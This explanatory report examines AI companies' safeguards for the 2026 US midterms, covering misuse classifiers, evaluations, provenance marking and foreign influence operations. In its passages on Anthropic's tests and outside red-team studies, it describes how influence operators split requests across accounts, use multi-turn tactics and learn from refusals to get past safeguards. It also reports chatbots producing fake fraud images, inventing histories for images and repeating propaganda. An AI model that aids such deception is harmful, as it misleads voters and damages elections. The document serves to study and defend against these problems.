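The threshold is especially important because violations are rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes a one-week study of 250,000 conversations, in which about 0.002 percent contained requests that broke the company's election rules. At that rate, a million conversations would contain about twenty violations. Suppose a classifier catches eighteen of them and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in every thousand. Reviewers would then receive about 1,018 conversations, of which fewer than 2 percent were real violations.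 These error rates are invented, since the companies' election plans do not give the real ones, but any classifier that looks for something this rare has the same problem. A stricter threshold would reduce the reviewers' work but miss some of the eighteen violations.

The 0.002 percent figure includes only violations that Anthropic could recognize. After the vote, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) again reported that misuse had remained rare. An influence operation can be hard to recognize from a single conversation, because an operator can divide the work so that every request looks ordinary. One account might ask for a biography of a retired nurse in Ohio, another for a complaint about hospital closures, and a third for ten ways to shorten the complaint.

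Threat intelligence investigators look for what connects such accounts. They may find that all three use the same payment card, are active only during office hours in a distant time zone, or repeat an odd phrase in their instructions. They can then ban the accounts together and search for others with the same habits. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company's team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations, surveillance and fraud. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, when it saw fit, shared intelligence with authorities and other companies. OpenAI has a similar team, called Intelligence and Investigations, and has published reports on its findings since February 2024.

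Anthropic's team reported that the sophistication of a cyberattack no longer reliably indicates who is responsible, because a lone hacker with AI can do what used to require a skilled group. Propaganda may also have become harder to trace, because chatbots can correct the clumsy English that used to give some foreign operators away.

### Voting information and vote counts

Both companies also had to keep their chatbots from misinforming voters who asked honest questions. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, was trained on data that stopped in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on the model's abilities and safety. That data could not include a polling place's move in September.

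OpenAI and Anthropic both turned to Democracy Works, which runs TurboVote, for voting information. Democracy Works works with state and local election officials to compile registration rules, deadlines and voting locations, and monitors these for changes. In 2024, ChatGPT sent people who asked about voting to another website. By 20 October 2026, OpenAI had built the Democracy Works data into ChatGPT for American users in many languages, so ChatGPT could give the deadline or address in its reply, with a link to an official source.

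Anthropic's April plan relied on a banner linking to TurboVote, as in 2024. In October the company prepared to have Claude draw on Democracy Works' data to give voting details for each state, along with current election results, according to 630 KHOW's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026).

A banner leads to good information even when the chatbot's answer is wrong, but only for users who click on it. Data inside the chat reaches everyone who asks, though the model still has to match the voter to the right place and repeat the deadline correctly. Anthropic described the banner as a feature of Claude.ai, so people who use Claude through another company's product may never see it.

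OpenAI arranged for ChatGPT to show live vote counts from the Associated Press in the United States and Brazil after the polls closed. Without such a feed, a chatbot that searches the web can easily present an hour-old article about a race as current. Live counts can also mislead, since the first ballots counted may not resemble the rest. OpenAI reminded users that election officials remain the authority on certified results.

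*OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*, in the trade publication Campaigns & Elections, cited a Rainey Center poll in which about one in five voters said they had used, or might use, AI tools to learn about politics or decide how to vote. Of those voters, 43 percent would use the tools to check facts. David Becker, who runs the Center for Election Innovation & Research, told CyberScoop that he welcomed OpenAI's plan because false claims about elections sometimes came "from leaders in high office". He hoped other platforms would accept the same responsibility.

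### Provenance markers and cartoonification

OpenAI marked its images with both C2PA and SynthID, the two markers named in the 2024 accord. It signs the C2PA metadata with a cryptographic key, so anyone with suitable software can confirm that the signature is OpenAI's and that nobody has altered the file. But a screenshot creates a new file without that metadata.

SynthID, a watermark developed by Google, can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. It holds less information than C2PA metadata, so OpenAI presents the two as complementary. In May, OpenAI announced that it was adding SynthID to images made through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API for outside developers. Including the API partly addresses Warner's request about resold products, because outside apps that use OpenAI's image generator receive images that are already marked.

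OpenAI also previewed a public website where anyone can check an image for the company's markers. A positive result shows that the image passed through OpenAI's tools, but not that the scene is fake. Someone could use an AI editor to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph of a broken voting machine, then cite the marker as proof that the scene was fake. Users can learn very little from a negative result, because the image might be a genuine photograph, come from another company's generator, or have lost its markers. Bernard noted that OpenAI acknowledges in its guidance for the site that people can remove them.

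Warner had asked for visible watermarks, but OpenAI's are invisible, so they don't help a person scrolling through a feed unless the social network reads them and adds a label. OpenAI cannot make the networks do this. Its plan also proposed no marker for text, which is all that Claude produces and the cheapest material for an influence operation. According to Bernard, Google appears to apply SynthID to text as well.

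OpenAI endorsed two Senate bills alongside these measures. One would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. The other would have the Election Assistance Commission write voluntary guidance on AI for election offices. Bernard observed that neither bill seemed to place any burden on the companies whose models make the content.

Cartoonification, which OpenAI described in its October update, applies before an image is made. If a user asks ChatGPT for an image of election interference, or one that might discourage people from voting, the system draws a stylized illustration. A request for poll workers shredding ballots, for example, should produce something that resembles an editorial cartoon. OpenAI wanted to keep people from mistaking an imagined scene for documentary evidence while still allowing satire and commentary, which a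 blanket refusal would have blocked.

The method depends on ChatGPT recognizing what the picture is for. A user could ask for two men loading cardboard boxes into a van at night, never mention an election, and add the caption "ballots leaving the county warehouse" after downloading the image. A filter on the image request can't detect a caption added later. Drawings can also do harm, such as a cheerful poster with the wrong election date. OpenAI stated that its bans on interference and demobilization apply to cartoons as well.

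### Cyber tools for election authorities

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model drew attention to the danger of AI cyberattacks. It could reportedly find software flaws that the most experienced human experts would miss. *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026), which the Brennan Center published in response to these reports, called the threat to elections heightened but not new. Whoever finds a flaw first can exploit it or repair it, so there was a good case for giving defenders such tools early.

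OpenAI made its offer through Daybreak, a group of programmes for making software safer. One of them, Codex Security, searches a developer's code for vulnerabilities, tests whether they are real and helps fix them. Another, Trusted Access for Cyber, lets verified people use OpenAI's most advanced models for defensive work. As of May, OpenAI had offered both to voting-system manufacturers registered with the Election Assistance Commission and was arranging briefings for state officials through their national associations. By October it was offering manufacturers and state election authorities free special access to its models for cyber defence, and was working with companies that sell other election services.

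Changes to certified voting software generally need testing and approval, so a manufacturer that discovered a flaw in October had little chance of installing a fix everywhere by 3 November. Websites and voter registration systems are usually easier to update. OpenAI did not report how many manufacturers or states accepted the offer. The free tools could not replace the staff the federal cybersecurity agency had lost, because a small election office still needs someone who can act on a list of vulnerabilities.

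Anthropic had given selected partners, including some in the US government, access to Mythos Preview. When Bernard compared the companies' plans in June, Anthropic had not announced a cyber programme specifically for elections.

### How Anthropic tested Claude

Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each scored 99 percent for political even-handedness in Anthropic's October post, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The site, which is machine-run, found no statement of how many prompts were used or who graded the responses. In April, the older Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96. The test presents requests from across the political spectrum and penalizes a model that, for example, defends one side at length and gives the other a single sentence. It does not measure accuracy, such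 as whether a chatbot gives voters the correct polling date.

Results on misuse were more mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model scored slightly below July's Opus 5 on election integrity, though within the margin of error. It also did worse than Opus 5 in longer conversations about influence operations. Anthropic had thus released a more capable model six weeks before the vote, but one that was weaker at resisting an abuse its election team would be looking for. The company's monitoring after release may have compensated for this.

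In April, Anthropic had explained how it designed its misuse tests. The simplest used 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful, such as attempts to obtain election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content or help with civic engagement. Claude had to decline the harmful requests and fulfil the others, so a model that refused everything would have scored 50 percent. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to every prompt, and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent of them, or all but one.

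A model that handles 300 harmful prompts without a mistake could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1 percent on similar prompts, at 95 percent confidence. That limit may not apply to real attempts to misuse Claude, because the people making them have no reason to choose similar prompts.

A harder test used simulated multi-turn conversations in which the user followed the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation. The user might first ask what worries suburban parents, then request a few sample characters, and finally ask for posts from those characters. None of these messages needs to look alarming on its own. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90 percent of the time. In July, Anthropic introduced a new set of multi-turn election tests, on which Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline responses than its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

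Before launching Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Anthropic also tested, for the first time, whether a model could run an influence operation alone, from the plan to the last post. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the model used simulated social media tools in a mock environment and had to deal with moderation and opposition from other users. One of the two scenarios was a campaign to suppress votes through astroturfing, which means faking a grassroots movement. To measure raw ability, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model, with less of the training that teaches it to refuse.

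With their normal training and safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. Anthropic then updated the test, so the April results cannot safely be compared with later ones. In July it found the helpful-only Opus 5 "well below" the level needed to run an operation unaided. In September the helpful-only Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. The refusals clearly provided much of the protection, and an operator who got around them would have had a useful but imperfect assistant.

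The multi-turn scores look weaker against an adversary who keeps trying. Opus 4.7 failed in 6 percent of test conversations. At that rate, an operator who starts ten conversations has about a 46 percent chance of at least one failure. At Sonnet 4.6's rate of 10 percent, the chance is about 65 percent. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. In practice they are not, because Anthropic may ban the account after the third attempt, and the operator learns from each refusal what to avoid. Some of the test failures might also have been too mild to be of much use to an operator.

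Real adversaries learn this way. Anthropic's September threat report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware. If the malware was detected, the agents rewrote it and tried again until it wasn't. An influence operator could use Claude's refusals as feedback in the same way, and a fixed set of simulated conversations would not measure how long Claude could keep refusing.

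Results also depend on where people use the model. In July, Anthropic found that Claude handled harmful requests better on Claude.ai, where safety instructions in the system prompt accompany every conversation, than through the developer interface without such instructions. A model's score in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its score in the other. Anthropic wrote the prompts for its election tests and defined an appropriate response, but it published the method and data for its bias test so that others could repeat it. OpenAI's election plan mentions a bias evaluation but gives no scores for election misuse, so the companies' results cannot be compared.

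The last of the April tests measured how often Claude searched the web for up-to-date information before answering election questions. Anthropic used more than 200 questions about candidates, voting procedures, dates and key races, each worded in three ways. Opus 4.7 searched 92 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95 percent. Anthropic concluded that Claude consistently directed people to current information, though Opus 4.7 answered about one question in twelve without searching. The score did not reflect whether Claude found a reliable page, read it correctly or gave the voter the right date. Outside testers examined the content of the answers that autumn.

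## Outside tests of chatbots and image generators before the vote

From May 2026 until the day before the vote, independent groups published tests of the main AI products. They tested whether image generators would make convincing fakes and whether chatbots gave voters correct information. The companies had released few results on either question.

### Fake pictures of ballot fraud

In one set of tests, several chatbots made lifelike pictures of supposed election fraud. The scenes included someone cramming a mailbox with ballots, a would-be voter showing a foreign passport, and an FBI investigation of a group that registers voters. The chatbots also forged government documents and made deepfake videos in which officials seemed to confirm conspiracy theories. Toluse Olorunnipa called the results "ominous" in a report in The Atlantic, which Political Wire quoted on 9 October in *The Many Ways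 AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026).

These were almost certainly the Brennan Center's tests, because the pictures closely match ones its researchers have described. The center ran its study from February to August 2026 and published it that August as *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*. Lawrence Norden, who heads the center's work on elections, and his colleague Abdiaziz Ahmed helped write it. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed 2026) lists a picture of someone pushing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a forged federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and an invented raid on a voter registration drive. The products Ahmed and Norden have named include ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, xAI's Grok and the video generator Runway.

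Norden described the method in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The team picked false stories that return at every election and asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for images that would seem to prove them. Most chatbots declined to help on that scale. Grok agreed and said that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. Every image, video or audio tool then produced "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, many very convincing. Some tools added government seals or real officials that the testers had not requested.

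That result shows that none of the tools was dependable, but it doesn't rank them. Norden's description would fit a tool that complied with 30% of requests as well as one that complied with 90%. *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) concluded from tests of six models that people could easily get past the election safeguards. This is a fair reading of how the models behaved, but companies have other defences. An investigator can still notice an account that asks for dozens of ballot fraud scenes and ban the user, and the study did not measure how often that happens.

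OpenAI introduced cartoonification after the first round of tests, in which ChatGPT occasionally made realistic fakes and its fast mode applied the rules less strictly than its slower one. When the researchers repeated their image requests in October, ChatGPT consistently responded to those about election fraud with cartoons. When asked for the fake federal memo, the fast mode drew a cartoon and the slower mode refused. OpenAI described the practice in its update of 20 October, two days before the Brennan Center published the new results. The findings in The Atlantic were therefore probably out of date for ChatGPT by the time people voted.

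Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, reran the spring tests on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting, with some garbled text, after refusing to make it in April. Anyone who got a cartoon from ChatGPT could therefore try another generator for a photorealistic version.

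Ahmed also criticized a kind of partial refusal. When asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway generated the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Ahmed argued that a flat refusal may sometimes be better, since a forger can easily finish a nearly complete fake. Cartoonification partly avoids this problem, because a forger would have to change the picture's whole style rather than one object.

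NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, got a much less favourable result for OpenAI in late October. Its *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new image generator made pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. This does not necessarily contradict the Brennan Center's findings. OpenAI had promised drawings for requests that showed election interference or might discourage voting, and an embarrassing scene with a candidate does neither. The new generator may also have behaved differently from the one the Brennan Center tested. In either case, the drawings covered only some of the images a dishonest campaign might want. OpenAI had been stricter in 2024, when DALL·E rejected requests for images of real politicians.

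Even so, when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried 40 prompts on image generators including Midjourney and ChatGPT Plus in 2024, it obtained election disinformation in 41 percent of cases. It published the results in *Fake Image Factories*. The two percentages don't show that the rate doubled in two years, because the groups used different prompts and tools. The Brennan Center's rerun is better evidence of change because it repeated the same requests.

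The Brennan Center also gave its fake images back to chatbots and asked whether the images were authentic. Most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had made themselves. Norden said some invented a history for the image, tying it to a supposed event or crediting it to a real photographer.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August, requires companies to label the images their products generate with provenance data and to offer the public a free detection tool. But Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots did not check for these labels. Without them, a chatbot has to judge by appearance, and a good fake looks like a photograph. Norden added that the law lets each company use a label that only its own tools can read, so ChatGPT might not recognize Gemini's. He wanted a shared standard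 or a tool that could read every company's labels. For now, a voter who asks a chatbot about a suspicious picture may become more convinced that it is real.

### How chatbots answered conspiracy theories

The Brennan Center's findings on text were more encouraging. Norden had feared that chatbots would become a new source of election falsehoods because they tend to flatter users and give way when pushed. His team took false claims from the profiles and social media feeds of election deniers, on subjects including rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and voting by noncitizens. They put the claims to six chatbots while posing as people who sympathized with them. All six disputed every claim, even under repeated questioning.

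The chatbots often praised the user's patriotism or healthy suspicion before giving the facts. Norden thought this might make them more persuasive than a blunt correction, and cited research on how to talk to suspicious people. His study could not confirm this because the researchers asking the questions did not believe the claims.

The supporting details were much less reliable. Half of all responses had a factual error or a bad citation. One in three had a factual error, one in three had a broken link or a misleading citation, and roughly one in six had both. Asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, Claude rightly said no and explained the checks that make this implausible. But it added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. A sceptical user who noticed the error might dismiss the rest of the answer.

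Many of the broken links led to pages from the Justice Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that the Trump administration had taken down. The federal cutbacks weakened the chatbots' answers as well as support for election offices. Norden saw a harder problem if an agency that chatbots treat as reliable began to publish false information. He did not know whether the chatbots would keep citing it.

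The test used only familiar theories, which journalists and courts had refuted many times in text that the models could learn from. Norden expected the false stories of 2026 to repeat the same themes with new details, such as another late delivery of ballots in another county. That expectation is reasonable for claims about the voting system but less so for claims about individual candidates, because a new lie may have no published rebuttal for the first day or two. Some chatbots did repeat a false story about the Texas Democrat James Talarico before the vote.

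### When, where and how to vote

A voter is more likely to ask a chatbot about a deadline than about a bribed election worker. About a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism. Those who rely on a wrong date can lose their vote even if nobody tried to deceive them.

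In November, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of the chatbots' answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If the testers put the same number of questions to each chatbot, the other four averaged about 7 percent.

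Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. This is plausible because the voting banner is a feature of Claude.ai, and Anthropic's own tests had shown that Claude behaved differently in the two settings. The same issue came up in 2024, when election officials and other experts judged half of the answers from leading models inaccurate. The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) acknowledged that the testers had used developer interfaces, which don't always give the same answers as the public websites.

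But the nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's web interface. If so, the choice of interface explains little of the one-in-three rate. Timing might explain some of it, since Anthropic was still preparing in mid-October to supply Claude with state voting details from Democracy Works, too late to help with a question asked on 5 October. Errors on the developer interface also matter because voters may use other companies' products built on it. Microsoft responded that it had improved Copilot's election answers, which would help later users, but it did not dispute the October figure.

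The result for Claude is compatible with Anthropic's own test from April, in which Claude searched the web for more than nine in ten election questions. Searching is only the first step towards a correct answer, and rare errors at each later step can add up to frequent wrong answers. To tell an Ohio voter the last day to return her mail ballot, the model has to find a page from the right state or county, check that it was written for this election and not the last one, and distinguish the general election from the primary. It must then determine whether the deadline refers to the postmark or to the ballot's arrival, and repeat the date correctly. If the model got each of those five steps right 97 percent of the time, a figure invented for illustration, and mistakes at one step didn't affect the others, about 14 percent of its answers would be wrong.

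The websites make the job harder. The United States has about 10,000 election jurisdictions, and Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) describes voters searching for the right page among scattered official sites. A search engine may rank a popular news article from 2024 above a county notice posted last week. Ready-made data from Democracy Works lets a chatbot skip the first few steps. This may be one reason ChatGPT, which had that data by 20 October, did better than Claude, but it cannot be the whole reason, given how well some of the other chatbots did.

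Other groups found faults at different rates, partly because they counted different things. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections had at least one factual error. Forum AI's higher figure of 90 percent also included answers that failed on bias or choice of sources, where graders can more easily disagree.

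The day before the vote, Wilkins (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* on a review of 3,000 voter guides that people had generated with leading chatbots. The chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48 percent. Because that is the worst result in the review, it is a poor measure of a typical chatbot's accuracy. Voter guides are also hard to get right, since one may have to cover a dozen races along with the dates and rules.

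An accurate answer can also be incomplete. A chatbot might, for example, give the correct polling place but leave out the identification the voter has to bring. The States United Democracy Center, which works on election rules, tested ChatGPT and Google AI on common questions for its *AI and Elections*. Accuracy had improved, but the answers were incomplete and inconsistent. According to a States United release, the two products directed voters to authoritative election information less than half the time. A link to the state's website would have let voters find the missing information themselves.

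None of these rates measures how likely a chatbot is to give an individual voter a wrong answer. Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III, three MIT researchers studying how chatbots respond to different voters, told Hsu in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. If two people can ask about the same race and get different answers, a tester's results may not match what a voter sees at home. Still, several groups working separately found frequent mistakes, so one badly designed test is unlikely to explain the problem.

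### Errors and deliberate misuse

The tests uncovered two problems, errors and misuse, either of which can give a voter the same false date. An error is a wrong answer to an honest question, such as when a man asks ChatGPT for his registration deadline and gets the one from 2024. Misuse occurs when someone asks the product for help deceiving others. A request for a leaflet with a false deadline to post through opponents' doors, for example, is attempted demobilization.

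A war room is suited to catching misuse. The leaflet request breaks a rule, so a classifier may flag it and investigators can look for related accounts. Speed matters because the person behind the request may be about to publish. The Brennan Center's image requests were of this kind, although they came from researchers.

A war room can see almost no sign of a chatbot's errors. A voter who gets the wrong deadline has broken no rule and probably thanks the chatbot and leaves, so the conversation looks like a success. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the answer with the official one, which in practice means testing thousands of questions for many jurisdictions before the vote. That is slow work for data specialists and election officials, and a team that assembles in the last week has little time for it.

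Wrong answers are probably also much more common than requests that break the rules. At the rate Anthropic measured, a million Claude conversations would contain about twenty requests that broke its election rules. If a thousand of them included a question about voting logistics, and Claude got one in three wrong, more than three hundred people would receive bad information. The thousand is a guess, and the comparison ignores how many people each case misleads. A wrong answer usually misleads one person, while a fake picture might mislead anywhere from none to a million.

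A war room can correct a chatbot's errors once someone reports them. Suppose a judge extends a county's voting hours on the afternoon of Election Day, and an election official calls to complain that a chatbot is still giving the old closing time. Engineers and policy staff in the same room could confirm the change and correct the answer for everyone who asks later, but voters who had asked at lunchtime would still have the old time.

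## Deepfakes, foreign campaigns and AI advertising before the vote

By the autumn of 2026, researchers had used several AI tools to make convincing election fakes, and foreign operators and American campaigns were trying similar tools on voters. OpenAI's records include an early case.

### Chinese cartoons about data centres and tariffs

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published on 10 June, describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned for supporting apparent covert influence operations. Users in the first cluster, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", generated comments and images claiming that new AI data centres were driving up electricity prices for ordinary families. OpenAI believed the users had links to a Chinese government contractor, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives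 used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips about the power grid, which then appeared on X from accounts that were probably fake, next to links to real news stories.

The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs as an attempt to dominate technological competition. One cartoon showed Trump swinging a mallet labeled "Tech Dominance" into a wall labeled "Global Future". OpenAI could not tell who was behind the cluster, but connected it to a network of probably fake accounts that also falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

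Neither campaign gained much of an audience, and OpenAI found no sign that the data centre material had spread beyond the operators' own activity. The operators had also chosen subjects on which many Americans already agreed with them. Axios cited one poll in which 32 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their area, and another in which seven in ten said Trump's tariffs had raised the prices they paid. A few more comments on the same side were unlikely to change much, and any effect would have been almost impossible to detect.

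OpenAI had a stake in the issue because it needs new data centres. Evidence of Chinese propaganda against them could make sincere local opponents look like dupes, but OpenAI's Ben Nimmo avoided that conclusion. He told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that the operation was trying to interfere in it.

The case had little to do with any particular race, but it shows how much an AI company can learn from prompts. The Tech and Tariffs users had told ChatGPT to leave China's leader, Xi Jinping, out of the pictures and include only Trump. OpenAI could see that instruction, but someone who saw the finished cartoon on X would have seen an ordinary joke about the president.

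### Foreign use of AI by October

In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, a mid-October Bloomberg article, Drozdiak (2026) reported that all three countries were using AI to strengthen disinformation efforts ahead of the vote, citing independent researchers and people familiar with US intelligence. She wrote that foreign operators had used ChatGPT and Claude to plan propaganda campaigns abroad and that officials feared the same tactics against the midterms, but that it "wasn't clear they were currently doing so".

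Most of the known cases came from other countries. Anthropic had disabled accounts that used Claude to create and distribute content for Russian state media, including invented claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the country's 2025 parliamentary elections. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that a Russian operation had used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank and hire employees who did not know whom they worked for. The aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Iranian operators had used AI to polish articles and pitches to editors, and about a dozen online news outlets around the world published the articles. The operators also generated social media comments, mostly about the Iran war but sometimes about US politics.

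Leah Siskind, who studies AI at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, asked why the same actors would not do this in the United States. Her suspicion is sensible, and the Iranian comments nearly confirmed it. But a comment on US politics is not necessarily an attempt to influence a congressional race, and the operation OpenAI found in Latin America does not show how many accounts were targeting Ohio.

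One of Drozdiak's sources said Russia was trying to discredit lawmakers who had supported Ukraine, China was concentrating on races that mattered to US-China policy, and Iran wanted to weaken confidence in American elections generally. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue worried most about AI agents that could run a whole campaign, from studying the audience to distributing the posts. Anthropic's tests that year suggested this was still some way off, since even its most capable models, with their safeguards removed, needed substantial human direction.

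Evidence of Russian activity became firmer within a week, when Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, disclosed that they had received a classified report on Russian interference. According to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), the report described a Russian effort to use AI to discredit particular candidates and the vote itself. Because the report is classified, the public has to rely on the two lawmakers' account of it, but Russian use of AI against the midterms was by then well supported. It was still unclear whether any of that AI came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

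Some of the material had been circulating since early September. Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, found AI-generated videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appeared to urge people not to vote for Democrats. It attributed them to Matryoshka, a bot network that posted clips on X under the logos of real news outlets. Lead Stories' *FAKE New York Times Videos Of Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris, Sean Astin* (2026) debunked a similar set of videos on 24 September.

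Russian bots' posts on X may have reached few real people. Meduza, citing another Bloomberg investigation, reported that the posts could get up to 200,000 views in their first hour but then stopped gaining views. Almost nobody liked or reposted them. Posts that people enjoy usually keep gaining views as people share them, so the pattern suggests that the operators had bought or faked most of the views, which makes a high count weak evidence that voters saw a post.

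### The Talarico video

The Russian operation that attracted the most attention before the vote was a fake sex abuse video targeting James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. It reused a story from October 2024, when a Russian group that researchers call Storm-1516 spread a video in which a supposed former student accused Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president, of sexual abuse. Like Walz, Talarico had been a teacher. "The story is recycled," said Darren Linvill, a Clemson University professor who studies such operations, quoted in *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (Sellers, 2026), a newsletter article sympathetic to Talarico.

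The operators chose a real person, Zyon Lewis, whom Talarico had taught at a San Antonio middle school. Someone opened an X account in his name in September, about a month before using it. Lewis thought the operators had taken pictures and posts from his Facebook page. An AI company had little chance of noticing any of this, because finding a former pupil's public profile and opening an account don't require a chatbot. If the operators asked a chatbot to write the script, they could have left out Talarico's name and requested a monologue by a man describing abuse at school, which could pass for fiction.

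The account posted two videos on 20 October in which a man calling himself Lewis made the accusation to the camera. The real Lewis denied it the next day in a telephone interview for Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). "It's not me," he said, and called the video "very bad AI". He added that Talarico had never abused him and had been a great teacher. A detection tool rated the two clips 99.1 and 99.8 percent likely to be AI-generated. Lead Stories also noticed a monotonous voice, lip movements that did not match the sound and an unnaturally still body. Detectors can be wrong, so Lewis's denial is the best evidence that the video was fake. The detector scores and visible faults are better evidence that it was made with AI.

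An AI company could have done most at this stage, but only if the operators used its product. The maker of a video generator could have blocked requests to animate a real person's photograph, or traced the account afterwards. Claude doesn't produce video, so Anthropic could at most have refused to help with the words. Researchers traced the videos to a group, but that doesn't identify the tool used, and a group with state backing can run a downloaded model that no company monitors.

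**Posting and amplification.** Early voting in Texas had opened the day before. About 15 marketing bots reposted the accusation first, which made it look as if people were already talking about it. Larger political accounts then picked it up, including one with more than 185,000 followers. The threat intelligence company Alethea counted more than 850,000 views of the videos within 24 hours, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). Meduza, citing NBC News, reported more than 1.3 million views for a single post. These counts don't show how many people watched, and the bots may have inflated them, though the large accounts probably brought the story to some real readers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no power over any of these posts.

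Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, attributed the videos to Storm-1516 with "high confidence" on 21 October. Clemson University and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue reached the same conclusion. Linvill had found that accounts sharing the new material had also shared earlier Storm-1516 videos, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report. The researchers relied on evidence from behaviour and had no intercepted orders or payments, but the recycled story and the overlapping accounts support each other. Russia's embassy did not respond to the Associated Press and has previously denied interfering in US elections.

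X took down the original posts and suspended the users behind them, but copies were still online a week after the first post, some with hundreds of shares. By then a second video, a fake newscast about the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown, had misused the name and photograph of Haya Akbik, a former Brown intern. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth professor who studies deepfakes, called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake" and thought the Talarico video was probably AI-generated. CISA, which had publicly identified Russian videos in earlier elections, did not respond to the Associated Press's request for comment.

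### How chatbots repeated the accusation

NewsGuard found that the morning after the Talarico video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated its claim. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, described the episode in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* and argued that chatbots had become a way to distribute propaganda as well as make it. A claim in a chatbot's reply looks like the result of research, whereas someone who sees it in a stranger's post on X may wonder who is behind the post.

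AI Overview may matter because it appears above ordinary search results, where people see it without seeking it out. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, cites an American survey in which about two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary.

Brandt attributed the failure to a data void, a subject on which little reliable information exists yet. A chatbot that searches the web for a brand-new accusation finds the posts making it but no article refuting it. This explanation fits other tests. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot corrected the premise. Russia had shelled the monastery in June and NPR published its test at the end of August, so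 fact-checkers had had time to write about the claim, whereas the Talarico accusation was less than a day old.

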